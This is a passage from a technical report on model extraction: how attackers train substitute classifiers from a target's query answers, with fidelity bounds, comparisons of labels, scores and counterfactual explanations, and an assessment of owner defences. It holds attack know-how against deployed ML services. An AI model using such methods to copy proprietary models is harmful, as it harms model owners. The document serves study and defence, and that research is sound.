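They labelled 16,000 programs with the target's answers, converted the programs to pictures, and retrained only the last layer of Inception V3. As a check, they also trained a substitute with the target's input format and architecture.

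| What the substitute receives | Substitute | Its accuracy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture coloured by entropy | Inception V3, last layer retrained | 92% | 88.65% |
| Picture coloured by byte value | Inception V3, last layer retrained | 91% | 82.19% |
| Raw bytes | Same architecture as the target | 90% | 80.11% |

Both converted substitutes agreed with the target more often than the substitute that needed no conversion. This is good evidence that changing the format doesn't have to make a copy worse, but only weak evidence that it helps, because the picture-based substitutes were also the only ones with pre-training. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the pre-training mattered, since the substitutes had only 40% as many training programs as the target.

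The agreement figures also look better than they are. About 83% of the 11,810 test programs were malicious. If the target's reported accuracy of 93% held for both malicious and benign programs, a substitute that called every program malicious would agree with it about 78% of the time. The raw-bytes copy's agreement of 80.11% is barely higher. It is also lower than the two models' reported accuracies allow. Models that are 93% and 90% accurate on the same inputs must agree on at least 83% of them, so at least one of the two must have done worse on the test programs than reported. Of the three copies, only the entropy-based one agrees with the target much more often than the constant answer would.

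### Pictures and tables

Some input conversions are reversible. Papernot's group prepared photographs of traffic signs by resizing them to 32 by 32 pixels, subtracting the mean brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. Anyone who knows the mean and standard deviation can undo the last two steps. Resizing loses information, because many different large pictures shrink to the same small one. In this experiment, that loss could not create a mismatch between the two models, because the group had prepared the target's training pictures in the same way.

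Matching the target's input format includes matching its conventions, such as the order of the pixels. Papernot's group turned each 28-by-28 digit into a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1 by reading the picture row by row. A copier who reads it column by column gets a list of the same length and range, but the digit is flipped about its diagonal, and checking the list's length won't catch the mistake. The mistake may do little harm if the copier sends the correct list to the target and always gives the substitute the flipped one, because the substitute then sees flipped digits both in training and in use. It does more harm if the substitute is pre-trained on unflipped pictures, and a great deal if the copier flips the pictures in training but not in use.

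Tables have more conventions than pictures. A model that assesses loan applications might take age in years in the first column, monthly income in the second, and a code from 1 to 5 for type of employment in the third. A conversion has to get the order, the units and the codes right. Ali and Eshete's second target used EMBER, a public dataset that describes a million Windows programs by 2,351 features each. Its publishers released the features without the programs, so the researchers couldn't turn the programs into pictures and trained their substitutes on the same features as the target.

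That case also shows why $X$ has to be the set of inputs that the interface accepts. If a service takes whole programs and calculates 2,351 features from each one, the copier doesn't need to know what the features are. If the service takes the 2,351 numbers instead, the copier must know what each number means before converting a new program.

The two models must also use the same codes for their answers. One malware classifier might return 1 for malicious programs and another might return 1 for safe ones. Their fidelity would be 0% even if they sorted programs into the same two groups, and swapping the codes of either one would raise it to 100%. Substitute training normally avoids this problem because the target's own codes serve as the training labels.

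### When the answer is more than a label

**Embeddings.** An *encoder* turns an input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that other software can use, for example to find similar pictures. StolenEncoder, one of the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues survey, trains the substitute to match the target's embedding of each picture. Another, ContSteal, pulls the two models' embeddings of the same picture together and pushes embeddings of different pictures apart. Both attacks require the two models' embeddings to have the same length.

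If the substitute's embedding has 256 numbers and the target's has 512, the copier can use a linear map to convert the substitute's output to the target's length. But the converted outputs all lie in a slice of the 512-dimensional space with at most 256 dimensions, so the copy can't reproduce any variation outside that slice. For example, if the target's embedding has three numbers that vary independently with variances 5, 3 and 1, a two-number substitute with a linear map can at best reproduce the first two, which leaves an average squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 9. A substitute whose embedding is longer than the target's doesn't have this problem.

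Counting exact matches between embeddings makes little sense, so researchers measure the distances between them instead. How close the copy's embeddings must be to the target's depends on the use. If the copy's embeddings were the target's, all rotated in the same way, the distances between pictures would be unchanged, and the copy would find the same similar pictures in a new collection. But the rotation would have to be undone before the copy could be used to search a collection of stored target embeddings.

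**Bounding boxes.** An *object detector* returns a list of rectangles, each with a class and usually a score. Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) and Zhao and colleagues both mention detectors among the models that researchers have copied. Some detectors describe a box by two opposite corners and others by its centre, width and height, but you can calculate either description from the other. For example, a box with corners at $(20, 30)$ and $(60, 90)$ has its centre at $(40, 60)$, a width of 40 and a height of 60.

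The two conversions also have to be consistent with each other. If $a$ halves the size of the picture, $b$ has to double the coordinates of every box, and if pictures vary in size, $b$ needs the factor by which $a$ shrank each one. Deciding whether two boxes agree also requires a tolerance. A common measure is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Shifting the box above to the right by 10 pixels leaves an overlap of 1,800 square pixels out of 3,000, or 0.6, so the two boxes match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

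**Graphs.** A graph has *nodes*, such as the users of a social network, and *edges*, such as their friendships. A *graph neural network* might label each user by combining that user's attributes with those of connected users. To meet the requirement, the substitute has to accept both the attributes and the edges. If the input were reduced to attributes alone, any ordinary classifier could accept it, but it would lack the connections that partly determine the target's answers.

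According to the 2023 survey, the first attack of this kind copied a two-layer network. The attacker had part of the original training data and could see the graph around a node up to two steps away. Information travels only two steps in a typical two-layer network, so the attacker could see everything in the graph that affected the node's label. With about 70 queries, the copies agreed with their targets on 64% to 80% of answers. A later attack on the same type of model reached 84.6% to 89.6% with 60 to 120 queries. Both attacks used far fewer queries than attacks on image models do, though the attackers started with a good deal of information about the graph. Random inputs are less useful for graphs than for images, because a graph can vary in its connections as well as in its attributes.

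**Agents.** A *reinforcement-learning agent* learns by trial and error to choose actions in an environment such as a video game. Its input is an observation of the environment's current state, and its output is an action. The copier therefore needs observations in a form that the substitute can use, and a set of actions that both models share. If the target can steer to any angle but the substitute chooses among nine fixed angles, the copier can round the target's actions for training, but the substitute will never reproduce the angles in between. Behzadan and Hsu first used an agent's sequence of actions to predict which family of training algorithms had produced it, and then trained a substitute to imitate the agent.

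How fidelity is measured in these cases depends on the kind of answer. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that accuracy in predicting a vehicle's path is measured in metres of deviation, whereas accuracy in classifying images is measured as the share of correct labels. The amount a copier can learn from each query also depends on the kind of answer. A model that classifies every pixel in a picture reveals far more per query than one that gives a single class for the whole picture.

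### Format and meaning

The requirement only makes it possible to train the copy and compare it with the original. The copy's quality depends mainly on the queries and the training. For example, a model that answers 7 to every picture meets the requirement, since it accepts any 28-by-28 grey picture and returns a digit from 0 to 9, but it agrees with a good digit classifier only about 10% of the time.

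The same distinction applies to the inputs the copier sends. A digit classifier can't process a recording of someone saying "seven", because the format is wrong even though the meaning is right, but it can process a picture of a lorry, which has no meaning as a digit. The 2023 survey makes the distinction precise with two terms from research on transfer learning. A *domain* consists of a feature space, which is the set of possible inputs, and a probability distribution, which describes how common each input is. The format requirement concerns only the feature space, so unrelated photographs can meet it even if their distribution is very different from that of the target's training data.

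A substitute can have the same input and output formats as its target and still be a poor copy. Roberts and colleagues queried image classifiers with several kinds of random noise and trained substitutes with the same formats and architecture on the answers. According to the survey, the targets were between 88.62% and 99.03% accurate, while the substitutes ranged from 10.47% to 95.93% with 600,000 queries each. The worst substitute did about as well as guessing among ten classes, and the best came close to its target. A separate attack with noise worked on classifiers of handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Digits are much simpler than photographs, so noise may be enough to find the boundaries between them.

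A list of numbers can have the right length and still not be a possible input. Oliynyk and colleagues give the example of a vehicle's path, which must obey physical constraints that pixels do not. A path that puts a car in one town and, a second later, in another has the right format, but whether a service accepts it depends on the owner's checks. If the service rejects such paths, $X$ is smaller than the set of all inputs in the right format.

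### What a conversion throws away

Conversions can also limit fidelity, regardless of the amount of training. The fidelity bounds below are original to this report and are derived using only elementary probability.

Suppose two inputs become identical after conversion, so that $a(x) = a(x')$. The substitute receives the same thing both times and has no way to tell them apart. If the target gives them different answers, the substitute can't match both. For any converted input $z$, its best policy is to return whichever answer the target gives most often to the inputs that convert to $z$. It then agrees with the target on a share $\max_y P(f(x) = y \mid a(x) = z)$ of them. Choosing answers at random doesn't help, because the agreement is then a weighted average of the probabilities of the different answers, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. Averaging over all converted inputs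 gives

$$\text{Fidelity} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y} P\big(f(x) = y \mid a(x)\big)\Big].$$

Consider a target that sorts patterns into "vertical stripes" and "horizontal stripes", and takes pictures of 56 by 56 pixels. The substitute takes 28 by 28, so the conversion replaces each block of four pixels with its average. If the stripes are one pixel wide and alternate between black and white, every block contains two black pixels and two white ones, whichever way the stripes run:

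$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \to \tfrac12, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \to \tfrac12.$$

Both pictures shrink to the same plain grey. If the two patterns are equally common, the substitute can match the target on at most half of them. If 70% are vertical, it can match the target on 70% by always answering "vertical". If such stripes make up only 10% of the inputs, split evenly, and the conversion loses nothing that matters on the rest, the substitute can match the target on at most $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 95\%$ of all inputs.

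The ceiling on agreement is 100% whenever the converted input determines the target's answer. A reversible conversion guarantees this, as does one that discards only what the target discards. Ali and Eshete's target read only the first third of a megabyte of each program, so a copier could drop the rest without lowering the ceiling. Their entropy colouring discards information that the target receives, since it colours a run of one repeated byte black, whichever byte it is. Yet the substitute that used it agreed with the target more often than the one that kept the byte values.

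Both can be true because exact collisions like the two striped pictures are rare among real inputs. The ceiling for a sensible conversion is therefore often close to 100%, and the size of the training set or the quality of the substitute matters more. A lossy conversion can even help if it removes detail that the substitute would not have learned to use from a small training set.

Imitation learning has a close counterpart to this bound. Developers often train a "teacher" agent with full information about a simulated environment, then train a "student" to imitate it from camera images alone. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the resulting mismatch the *imitation gap* and traces it to "policy averaging", in which the student's behaviour blends what the teacher does in situations that look alike to the student. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and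 Stork (2026) state formally that some imitation error must remain if there is a nonzero chance of encountering states that give the student the same observation but lead the teacher to act differently. They also state that no error need remain if, given the student's observation, nothing else in the teacher's observation affects the teacher's action.

In one test environment, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The teacher receives all the neighbouring cells and never needs to turn round. The student receives only the three cells in front of it, so it has to turn to look around. A student that copied the teacher faithfully would not learn to turn, so closer copying can make it perform worse. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same difficulty, in which the expert never demonstrates the exploration that the imitator needs.

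Small mismatches can also add up, because each wrong action leads to a state that the teacher might never have entered. Mammadov and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on the difference in total reward,

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the mismatch at each step, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about $28{,}000\,R_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Total rewards can't differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$ in any case, so the bound guarantees something useful only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00005. Real agents may do much better than the worst case, but a copier can't assume that an agent with 99% fidelity at each step will play as well as the target.

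Their remedy is to train the teacher on only the information it shares with the student, so that it never learns behaviour the student can't reproduce. Someone copying another company's model can't do this, because the target is already trained, and can only look for a less wasteful conversion.

### Answers that depend on chance or on something hidden

The same reasoning applies when the input alone doesn't determine the target's answer. Suppose the target answers A to a particular input 80% of the time and B the other 20%, at random. A substitute that always answers A agrees with it 80% of the time, and no substitute can do better. In general,

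$$\text{Fidelity} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y} P\big(f(x) = y \mid x\big)\Big],$$

where the probability now covers the target's own randomness.

A substitute that also answered A 80% of the time at random would reproduce the target's behaviour perfectly, but it would score lower than one that always answered A. The substitute and the target would both answer A with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and both answer B with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so they would agree 68% of the time. Two runs of the target would also agree 68% of the time. Fidelity is therefore higher for a copy that always gives the most common answer than for one that behaves like the target. For a target with random answers, comparing how often the two models give each answer is more informative than counting matches.

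Repeated queries give a rough estimate of the ceiling. Suppose someone sends a sample of inputs twice, and the target gives the same answer both times for a share $r$ of them. For a single input whose possible answers have probabilities $p_y$, the chance of a repeat is $\sum_y p_y^2$, and

$$\sum_y p_y^2 \;\le\; \max_y p_y \;\le\; \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_y p_y^2}.$$

Averaging these inequalities over inputs puts the ceiling between $r$ and $\sqrt{r}$. A target that repeats itself 68% of the time has a ceiling between 68% and about 82%, which fits the 80% in the example. If it repeats itself 99% of the time, the ceiling is at least 99%, and randomness explains very little of any remaining disagreement.

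Hidden state has the same effect as chance for anyone who can't observe it. Suppose a game-playing agent reaches the same corridor with a key on half of its visits and without one on the other half, and turns left if it has the key and right if it doesn't. If the screen doesn't show the key, a substitute that receives only the current screen can match at most half of the turns. The copier can sometimes remove this limit by defining the input more broadly. The agent's decision depends on what happened earlier in the game, so if the copier records every screen since the start and gives the substitute the whole sequence, the substitute may be able to match every turn.

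The date of a query can be hidden state too. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that the model behind a commercial interface may change without outsiders knowing. If a copier collects half of the answers before an update and half after it, and the two versions disagree on 6% of inputs, a single copy can match at most 97% of answers drawn evenly from both versions. Recording the date of each query would let the copier separate the versions, but only if the copier suspected an update.

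### Classes that never appear in the answers

A substitute learns to predict a class from inputs that the target assigned to that class. Suppose the digit classifier labels none of a copier's 1,000 pictures as a 9. The substitute may still have an output for 9, because the copier knows there are ten digits. But no training pair raises the probability of 9 for any picture, and the loss for hard labels falls whenever the substitute moves probability from 9 to a digit that did appear. After training, the substitute will almost never answer 9.

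If $S$ is the set of classes that appear in the recorded answers, and the substitute only ever names classes in $S$, it must disagree with the target on every input whose answer lies outside $S$. Hence

$$\text{Fidelity} \;\le\; P\big(f(x) \in S\big).$$

If the target answers 9 for a tenth of the test pictures, the substitute can match it on at most 90% of them. This limit assumes that the service returns only labels, since confidence scores would reveal something about 9 even if 9 never had the highest score.

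If each of the copier's queries independently has probability $q$ of receiving a certain label, then $n$ queries all miss that class with probability $(1-q)^n$. For a class that receives one answer in a thousand, this is about 37% after 1,000 queries and 0.7% after 5,000. A copier that sends ordinary digits to a ten-digit classifier is unlikely to miss a class, but one that sends unrelated pictures to a classifier with hundreds of classes may miss some. Because $q$ depends on the copier's queries, a class that is common in normal use can still be missing if the copier's pictures never resemble it.

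Papernot's group avoided the problem by starting with ten drawings of each digit. Copiers without real data have to encourage variety in some other way. The 2023 survey describes a data-free attack by Sanyal and colleagues that rewards the generator for spreading its pictures across the classes. The pictures ended up almost evenly divided among them.

The limits can also act together. For a target that depends on chance or hidden state, a substitute that receives $a(x)$ and can name only the classes in $S$ satisfies

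$$\text{Fidelity} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y \in S} P\big(f(x) = y \mid a(x)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose several inputs convert to the same picture, and the target answers A to 50% of them, B to 30% and C to 20%. If A never appeared in the recorded answers, the substitute can match the target on at most 30% of those inputs.

A substitute needs to cover only the classes the copier wants. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Okada and colleagues in which the substitute had to reproduce an image classifier on only some of its classes. With the same query budget, it scored higher on this narrower task than a substitute that had to reproduce all of them. A copier who wants only some classes has chosen a smaller $Y$ and should measure fidelity only on inputs that belong to those classes.

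## How much does the detail of the target's answers matter?

A class that the target never returns as a hard label can still appear in its confidence scores, so a target can be easier or harder to copy depending on how much of its output the owner releases.

### Kinds of answer

The table shows what one query could return from a classifier with 256 classes, roughly from least to most informative.

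| Answer | What the copier receives |
|---|---|
| Hard label | One class name, at most 8 bits of information |
| Top five classes | Five class names with their scores |
| All confidence scores | 256 probabilities that add up to one |
| Explanation | For example, the smallest change to the input that would change the label |
| Embedding | The list of numbers from which the network's last layer calculates the scores |

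The first three rows are strictly ordered by how much they reveal. Anyone who has all the scores can work out the top five, and anyone who has the top five can work out the label, but not the reverse. A copier who receives the scores can still train on the labels alone, so having the scores can't be a disadvantage.

The last two rows, explanations and embeddings, are harder to place. An explanation usually comes with a label or scores, and its value depends on the type of explanation and model. An embedding contains everything the last layer uses, but it doesn't name a class, so the copier would still need some labelled examples. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and listed labels, scores, gradients and explanations as the answers that attackers used. Embeddings are not on that list, so their place at the bottom of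 the table is based on reasoning rather than a measured comparison.

### What the scores add

Suppose a target with classes A, B and C returns the scores (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) for one picture and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for another. Both pictures get the label A, but the scores also show that the first is near the boundary between A and B and is very unlikely to be C. A substitute trained only on the labels doesn't receive this information.

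The saving can be large when the target has a simple form. Earlier, a copier with only labels needed ten queries to locate an unknown threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Suppose the target also returns its probability $p$ of "yes", and that this follows the logistic curve

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\,(x - t),$$

where $t$ is the threshold and $w$ sets how steep the curve is. The copier queries $x = 0.2$ and gets 0.269, then queries $x = 0.6$ and gets 0.953. The left-hand side is about $-1$ at the first point and 3 at the second. It rises by 4 over a distance of 0.4, so $w = 10$ and $t = 0.3$. Two queries have found both numbers.

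No such formula exists for a large neural network, and its scores can also be a poor guide to an input's distance from the boundary. In *DualCF*, a paper on copying models from their explanations, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) observed that training pushes a network to give high scores to nearly all its training examples. The score then climbs steeply just past the boundary and flattens out, so an input with a score of 0.99 may still be close to the boundary. The more uniformly high the target's scores are, the less they add to its labels. In *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the classifier for diabetic eye disease was so confident about every picture that its answers did little to help the paper's adaptive method choose what to send next.

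### How large is the difference?

According to *Attackers Can Do Better*, every paper that compared scores with labels found that scores produced better substitutes. It cites six such papers. It also collects results from attacks on classifiers for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Each row below compares scores with labels for one attack at one number of queries.

| Query data | Queries | Measure | With scores | With labels | Difference |
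|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photographs | 100,000 | Accuracy | 88.20% | 53.60% | 34.6 points |
| Unrelated photographs, chosen by active learning | 10,000 | Fidelity | 77.29% | 64.23% | 13.1 points |
| Unrelated photographs, improved by reconstructing training data | 10,000 | Fidelity | 77.80% | 75.40% | 2.4 points |
| Generated pictures | 8 million | Accuracy | 91.24% | 84.51% | 6.7 points |
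| Generated pictures | 20 million | Accuracy | 91.34% | 78.72% | 12.6 points |

The first row, from *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, is an outlier. The active-learning attack in the second row later reached 81.57% fidelity with 100,000 labels for unrelated photographs, so such labels can produce a much better copy than one with 53.6% accuracy. The training in the first experiment probably made the loss of the scores more damaging than necessary. The other rows suggest a difference of 2 to 13 points on this task.

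More queries can make up for missing scores. With 30,000 labels, the active-learning attack reached 78.36% fidelity, slightly more than with 10,000 sets of scores. Scores cut the number of queries needed by a factor of about three, far less than the factor of about 100 in Tramèr's comparison on simpler models. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of commercial image recognition at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, so hiding the scores would have raised the copier's bill from $10–$20 to $30–$60.

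*Knockoff Nets* contains the most detailed test of partial answers. The researchers cut down the scores from a 256-class target in several ways, trained a copy on each version, and compared it with a copy trained on the full scores.

| What the copier receives | Accuracy relative to a copy trained on full scores |
|---|---|
| Label only | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Two highest scores | 0.91 |
| Five highest scores | 0.96 |
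| All scores, rounded to two decimals | 0.99 |

If a copy trained on full scores were right 75% of the time, a copy trained on labels would be right between 57% and 63% of the time. The loss in accuracy stayed in this range at every query budget the group tried, so extra queries did not close the gap here. The number of classes may explain why. If the answers were evenly spread, 10,000 labels would give a copier 1,000 examples of each class on CIFAR-10 but only about 39 of each on a task with 256 classes, whereas each set of scores would contain a number for all 256 classes.

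Most of the benefit comes from the first few scores, because classes with tiny scores barely affect the training loss.

Training on scores can make a copy more accurate than its target, though Orekondy and colleagues saw this with only one of their four targets. When they used pictures from the target's own distribution, the copy of the 256-class model classified 82.6% of test pictures correctly, compared with 78.8% for the target. They attributed this to a smoothing effect of training on scores, which discourages the copy from becoming too confident about individual pictures.

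The copier's method can matter more than the kind of answer the target gives. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists an earlier attack whose copy reached 58.95% accuracy using 8,000 labels for pictures from the original data. The paper's own attack started from a pre-trained network and reached 90.22% using 5,000 labels for the same kind of data. That difference is larger than most of the differences between copies trained on scores and copies trained on labels.

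Hiding the scores seems to hurt copiers most when they have no real data. One data-free attack reached 84.70% accuracy with scores and 29.58% with labels, although it made 13 million queries with scores and 6 million with labels. When a data-free method compares the answers to a picture and a slightly altered version of it, the scores nearly always differ a little, but the label is usually the same, so most label comparisons give the method nothing to learn from.

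Many experiments still give the copier the target's full scores. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* describes collecting them as part of the standard black-box setting in 2026. Such experiments may overstate how well a copier would do against a service that returns only labels.

### Blended pictures with labels only

One experiment seems to contradict the review, because its best copy learned from labels. Mosafi, David and Netanyahu (2019), in *Stealing Knowledge from Protected Deep Neural Networks Using Composite Unlabeled Data*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90.48% accuracy. They shrank more than 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to the target's format and trained one copy on the target's scores for them and another on its labels. For a third copy they blended the photographs in pairs,

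$$x = p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,x_2,$$

with the two pictures and the proportion $p$ chosen at random, and recorded only the target's label for each blend.

| Queries | Answers | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Scores | 89.10% |
| Ordinary photographs | Labels | 87.46% |
| Blended photographs | Labels | 89.59% |

Labels for blends can provide some of the information that scores would have given. If the target labels one photograph "dog" and another "car", the label has to change somewhere as the blend moves from the first to the second. A photograph that the target only just labels "dog" will usually lose that label after a little blending, while a clear case will keep it for longer. Labels for many blends therefore contain information about the target's confidence. Similarly, the ten labels in the threshold example located a point that two scores could have located.

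But the comparison is uneven. The group recorded answers for the ordinary photographs once and made a million new blends for every pass through the training data. The blends therefore required about 100 million queries over the 100 passes they plotted. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the blends would have cost about $50,000 and the ordinary photographs about $600.

The difference in accuracy between the best two copies is also small, at 49 of the 10,000 test pictures (0.49 percentage points), and each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Mosafi and colleagues didn't report a copy trained on blends with scores, which might have done better still. On the ordinary photographs, where the queries were the same, training on scores worked better than training on labels, as in the review. The experiment is good evidence that a copier can make up for not having scores by using many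 more, and more varied, queries, but it doesn't show that labels are as informative as scores.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

Some services also explain their answers. A bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant that an extra 500 in salary and 100 more points of credit score would have changed the decision. This is a *counterfactual explanation*. For a target with two classes, it is the nearest input $c$ that gets the other answer:

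$$c = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to } f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change.

Researchers have disagreed about whether counterfactual explanations, which show how an input could be changed to get a different answer, help copiers. Each counterfactual lies just across the target's decision boundary, and a copier with only labels has to search for such points. Some argued that a counterfactual reveals only a few facts about one case and leaves the model's internal logic hidden, but a copier can ask about many cases.

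The linear target from the earlier example, which answers "yes" when $u + v > 8$, shows how much one of these points can reveal. Suppose the copier asks about $(1, 2)$, gets a "no", and requests a counterfactual. If $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest route to a "yes" runs diagonally and crosses the boundary at $(3.5, 4.5)$. The service goes slightly further and returns $(3.6, 4.6)$. The copier then asks for a counterfactual to that point and gets $(3.4, 4.4)$, just back on the "no" side.

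The midpoint of the two counterfactuals, $(3.5, 4.5)$, lies on the boundary. The line joining them meets the boundary at a right angle, so the boundary must be $u + v = 8$. Two requests copied the target exactly, whereas ten queries with labels gave a fidelity of about 94%.

Wang and colleagues proved this for linear two-class models with any number of features. If the target's weights are $\theta$ and $x_0$ is the point where the route crosses the boundary, the two counterfactuals are

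$$c = x_0 + a\theta, \qquad c' = x_0 - a\theta,$$

for some number $a$ that depends on how far past the boundary the service goes. Their average is $x_0$, and their difference points in the direction of $\theta$. A point and a direction determine the whole boundary without any training.

However, the proof requires the service to use straight-line distance and go equally far past the boundary in both directions. A service that changed as few features as possible might return $(6.2, 2)$ and then $(5.8, 2)$. The midpoint would still lie on the boundary, but the pair would not reveal the boundary's slope. In the group's experiments on real datasets, straight-line distance also gave better copies than measures that favour changing few features, at least with few queries.

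The second counterfactual also solves a problem with an earlier method by Aïvodji and colleagues, which trained the substitute on each query together with its counterfactual. A substitute tends to put its boundary midway between training points of different classes, but the target's boundary is right next to the counterfactual and far from the query. In the example, the midpoint between $(1, 2)$ and $(3.6, 4.6)$ gives the line $u + v = 5.6$, which has a fidelity of only about 84%. With two counterfactuals on opposite sides, the midpoint is close to the target's boundary.

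No one had extended the proof to curved boundaries when *DualCF* appeared, so Wang and colleagues tested small neural networks on two artificial datasets and three real ones, two of them about credit. Training on pairs of counterfactuals gave the highest agreement when the copier made few queries. With more queries, the differences between methods shrank, and the copier with only labels did almost as well as the others. Counterfactuals seem to reduce the number of queries a copier needs more than they raise the fidelity it can eventually reach.

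An explanation can also be a *gradient*, which shows how the output would change if each input feature changed slightly. In a linear model, the gradient consists of the model's weights. The evidence that gradients help an attacker is weaker for image classifiers. An attack with gradients reached an estimated 88% accuracy with 1,000 queries, against 84.51% for the label-only attack in *Attackers Can Do Better*, but the two attacks had different targets. Another attack received explanations along with labels and reached 72.50% fidelity with 8,000 queries. The label-only attack did much better with 5,000 queries, so the explanations did not make up for a weaker method.

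### What an owner can hold back

An owner can return fewer classes, round the scores or add small errors to them. These changes also affect honest customers. For example, a clinic might send every eye picture with a top score below 0.9 to a doctor, which it couldn't do if the model returned only labels. Zhao and colleagues consider protection and performance particularly difficult to balance in high-stakes uses, which need both security and accuracy.

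The *Knockoff Nets* figures show how hard this balance is to strike. The copier would keep 99% of the accuracy if the service rounded its scores to two decimals, and 96% if it returned only the top five. The clinic would hardly notice either change. Rounding also has little effect in the threshold example, where using 0.27 and 0.95 in place of the original scores would lead the copier to put the threshold at 0.301 instead of 0.300. Removing the scores altogether would affect the copier much more, but it would also take away what the clinic needs.

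Owners can instead alter the scores while keeping the highest one in first place. Mosafi and colleagues describe a published defence that picks the alterations most damaging to a copy's training. Customers who only want the label are unaffected, but a copier can still train on the labels. At best, the defence makes the scores no more useful to a copier than the labels alone, and the comparisons above give an idea of how much that hinders copying.

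To do better, the owner has to change some of the labels, which hurts honest customers more than copiers. Suppose a service with ten classes replaces a fifth of its labels with random wrong ones. A customer who sends one picture has a one in five chance of getting a wrong label, but a copier who sends thousands can still learn the original rule, because the original label remains by far the most common among similar pictures.

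Oliynyk and colleagues tested this with smaller changes in 2025. They used one defence that perturbs the inputs and one that perturbs the outputs, each set to change about 1% of the target's labels. In most cases the substitute's performance fell by no more than 1%. They concluded that no current preventive defence protects an image classifier from attacks that use only labels. That is a broad claim to base on two defences. A service that gave more wrong answers might be better protected, though few customers would accept many more.

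Explanations raise the same difficulty. The owner could make counterfactuals less useful to copiers by making them less accurate or moving them further from the original input, but a refused applicant would then get worse advice. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) therefore adds a hidden mark to the counterfactuals while largely preserving their quality. Watermarks can help an owner show that someone has copied a model but don't prevent copying.

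Altering outputs and monitoring queries are the two most common kinds of defence in the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues. According to the survey, later attacks had weakened many published defences, and others worked only under particular conditions. A defence that did well against the attacks its designers tried may therefore do worse against new ones.

Withholding detail cannot fully prevent copying, because a classifier must return at least a label to be useful. Mosafi and colleagues point out that a label is the least information a service can give. A label reliable enough for a customer to act on is also reliable enough to train on. Returning only labels can make copying slower and more expensive, sometimes by a great deal, but every useful answer still gives the copier another training example.

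## Why can the substitute have a different architecture?

A classifier's answers, whether single labels or full sets of scores, don't include its architecture, and substitute training doesn't require that information. Oliynyk and colleagues write in their 2023 survey that the substitute may have the same architecture as the target but usually doesn't. *Attackers Can Do Better*, also by Oliynyk and colleagues, reviews 44 papers. In 34 of them, researchers tried a substitute with a different architecture from the target's, and in only six did they try only matching architectures.

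### The argument

Suppose two companies each run a digit classifier, one a neural network and the other a decision tree, and both return the same label for every one of a copier's 10,000 pictures. The copier then gets the same training set of picture-label pairs from either company. The loss depends only on those pairs, so if the copier starts from the same initial parameters and takes the pictures in the same order, training produces the same substitute. A pair $(x, f(x))$ doesn't record how the target computed $f(x)$, so the substitute can't depend on how the target computed it.

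The substitute can have a different architecture because different architectures can compute some of the same functions. For example, the rule "yes if $u > 5$" can be written as a decision tree with one split, a linear classifier with weights 1 and 0 and a constant of $-5$, or a neural network with a single neuron.

Two architectures that can't compute exactly the same function can often come close. The target in the eight-point example answered "yes" when $u + v > 8$, which a linear classifier computes exactly. A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase of horizontal and vertical pieces. If the tree cuts the range of $u$ from 0 to 8 into $k$ equal strips and uses the best threshold for $v$ in each, it disagrees with the target on $16/k$ per cent of the square. Sixteen strips give 99% fidelity and 160 give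 99.9%. The tree has to be larger than the linear classifier, though, with 33 leaves for sixteen strips compared with the classifier's three parameters.

The copier needs an architecture that can approximate the target's function, enough queries to determine that function, and training that finds a close match. Using the target's architecture may make this easier, but it isn't necessary.

An attacker can still infer something about the architecture from many answers. The 2023 survey describes an attack by Oh and colleagues, who trained 10,000 small digit-recognition networks with varied designs, then trained another model to predict a network's design and training settings from its answers. Its predictions were right 80.1% of the time on average, against 34.9% by chance, though preparing the 10,000 networks took 40 days on a graphics processor. The attack can work because networks with different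 designs tend to compute slightly different functions, and the answers reveal the function. If two architectures computed exactly the same function, no query could distinguish them.

### What universal approximation guarantees

Neural networks are a popular choice of substitute partly because of a family of results called *universal approximation theorems*. Take a continuous function $f$, such as one of the target's confidence scores, on a closed and bounded set of inputs $K$. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a network with one hidden layer,

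$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

that satisfies $|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $K$. Here $m$ is the number of hidden neurons and $\sigma$ is the function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. The theorem holds for all the usual choices of $\sigma$, including the one that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

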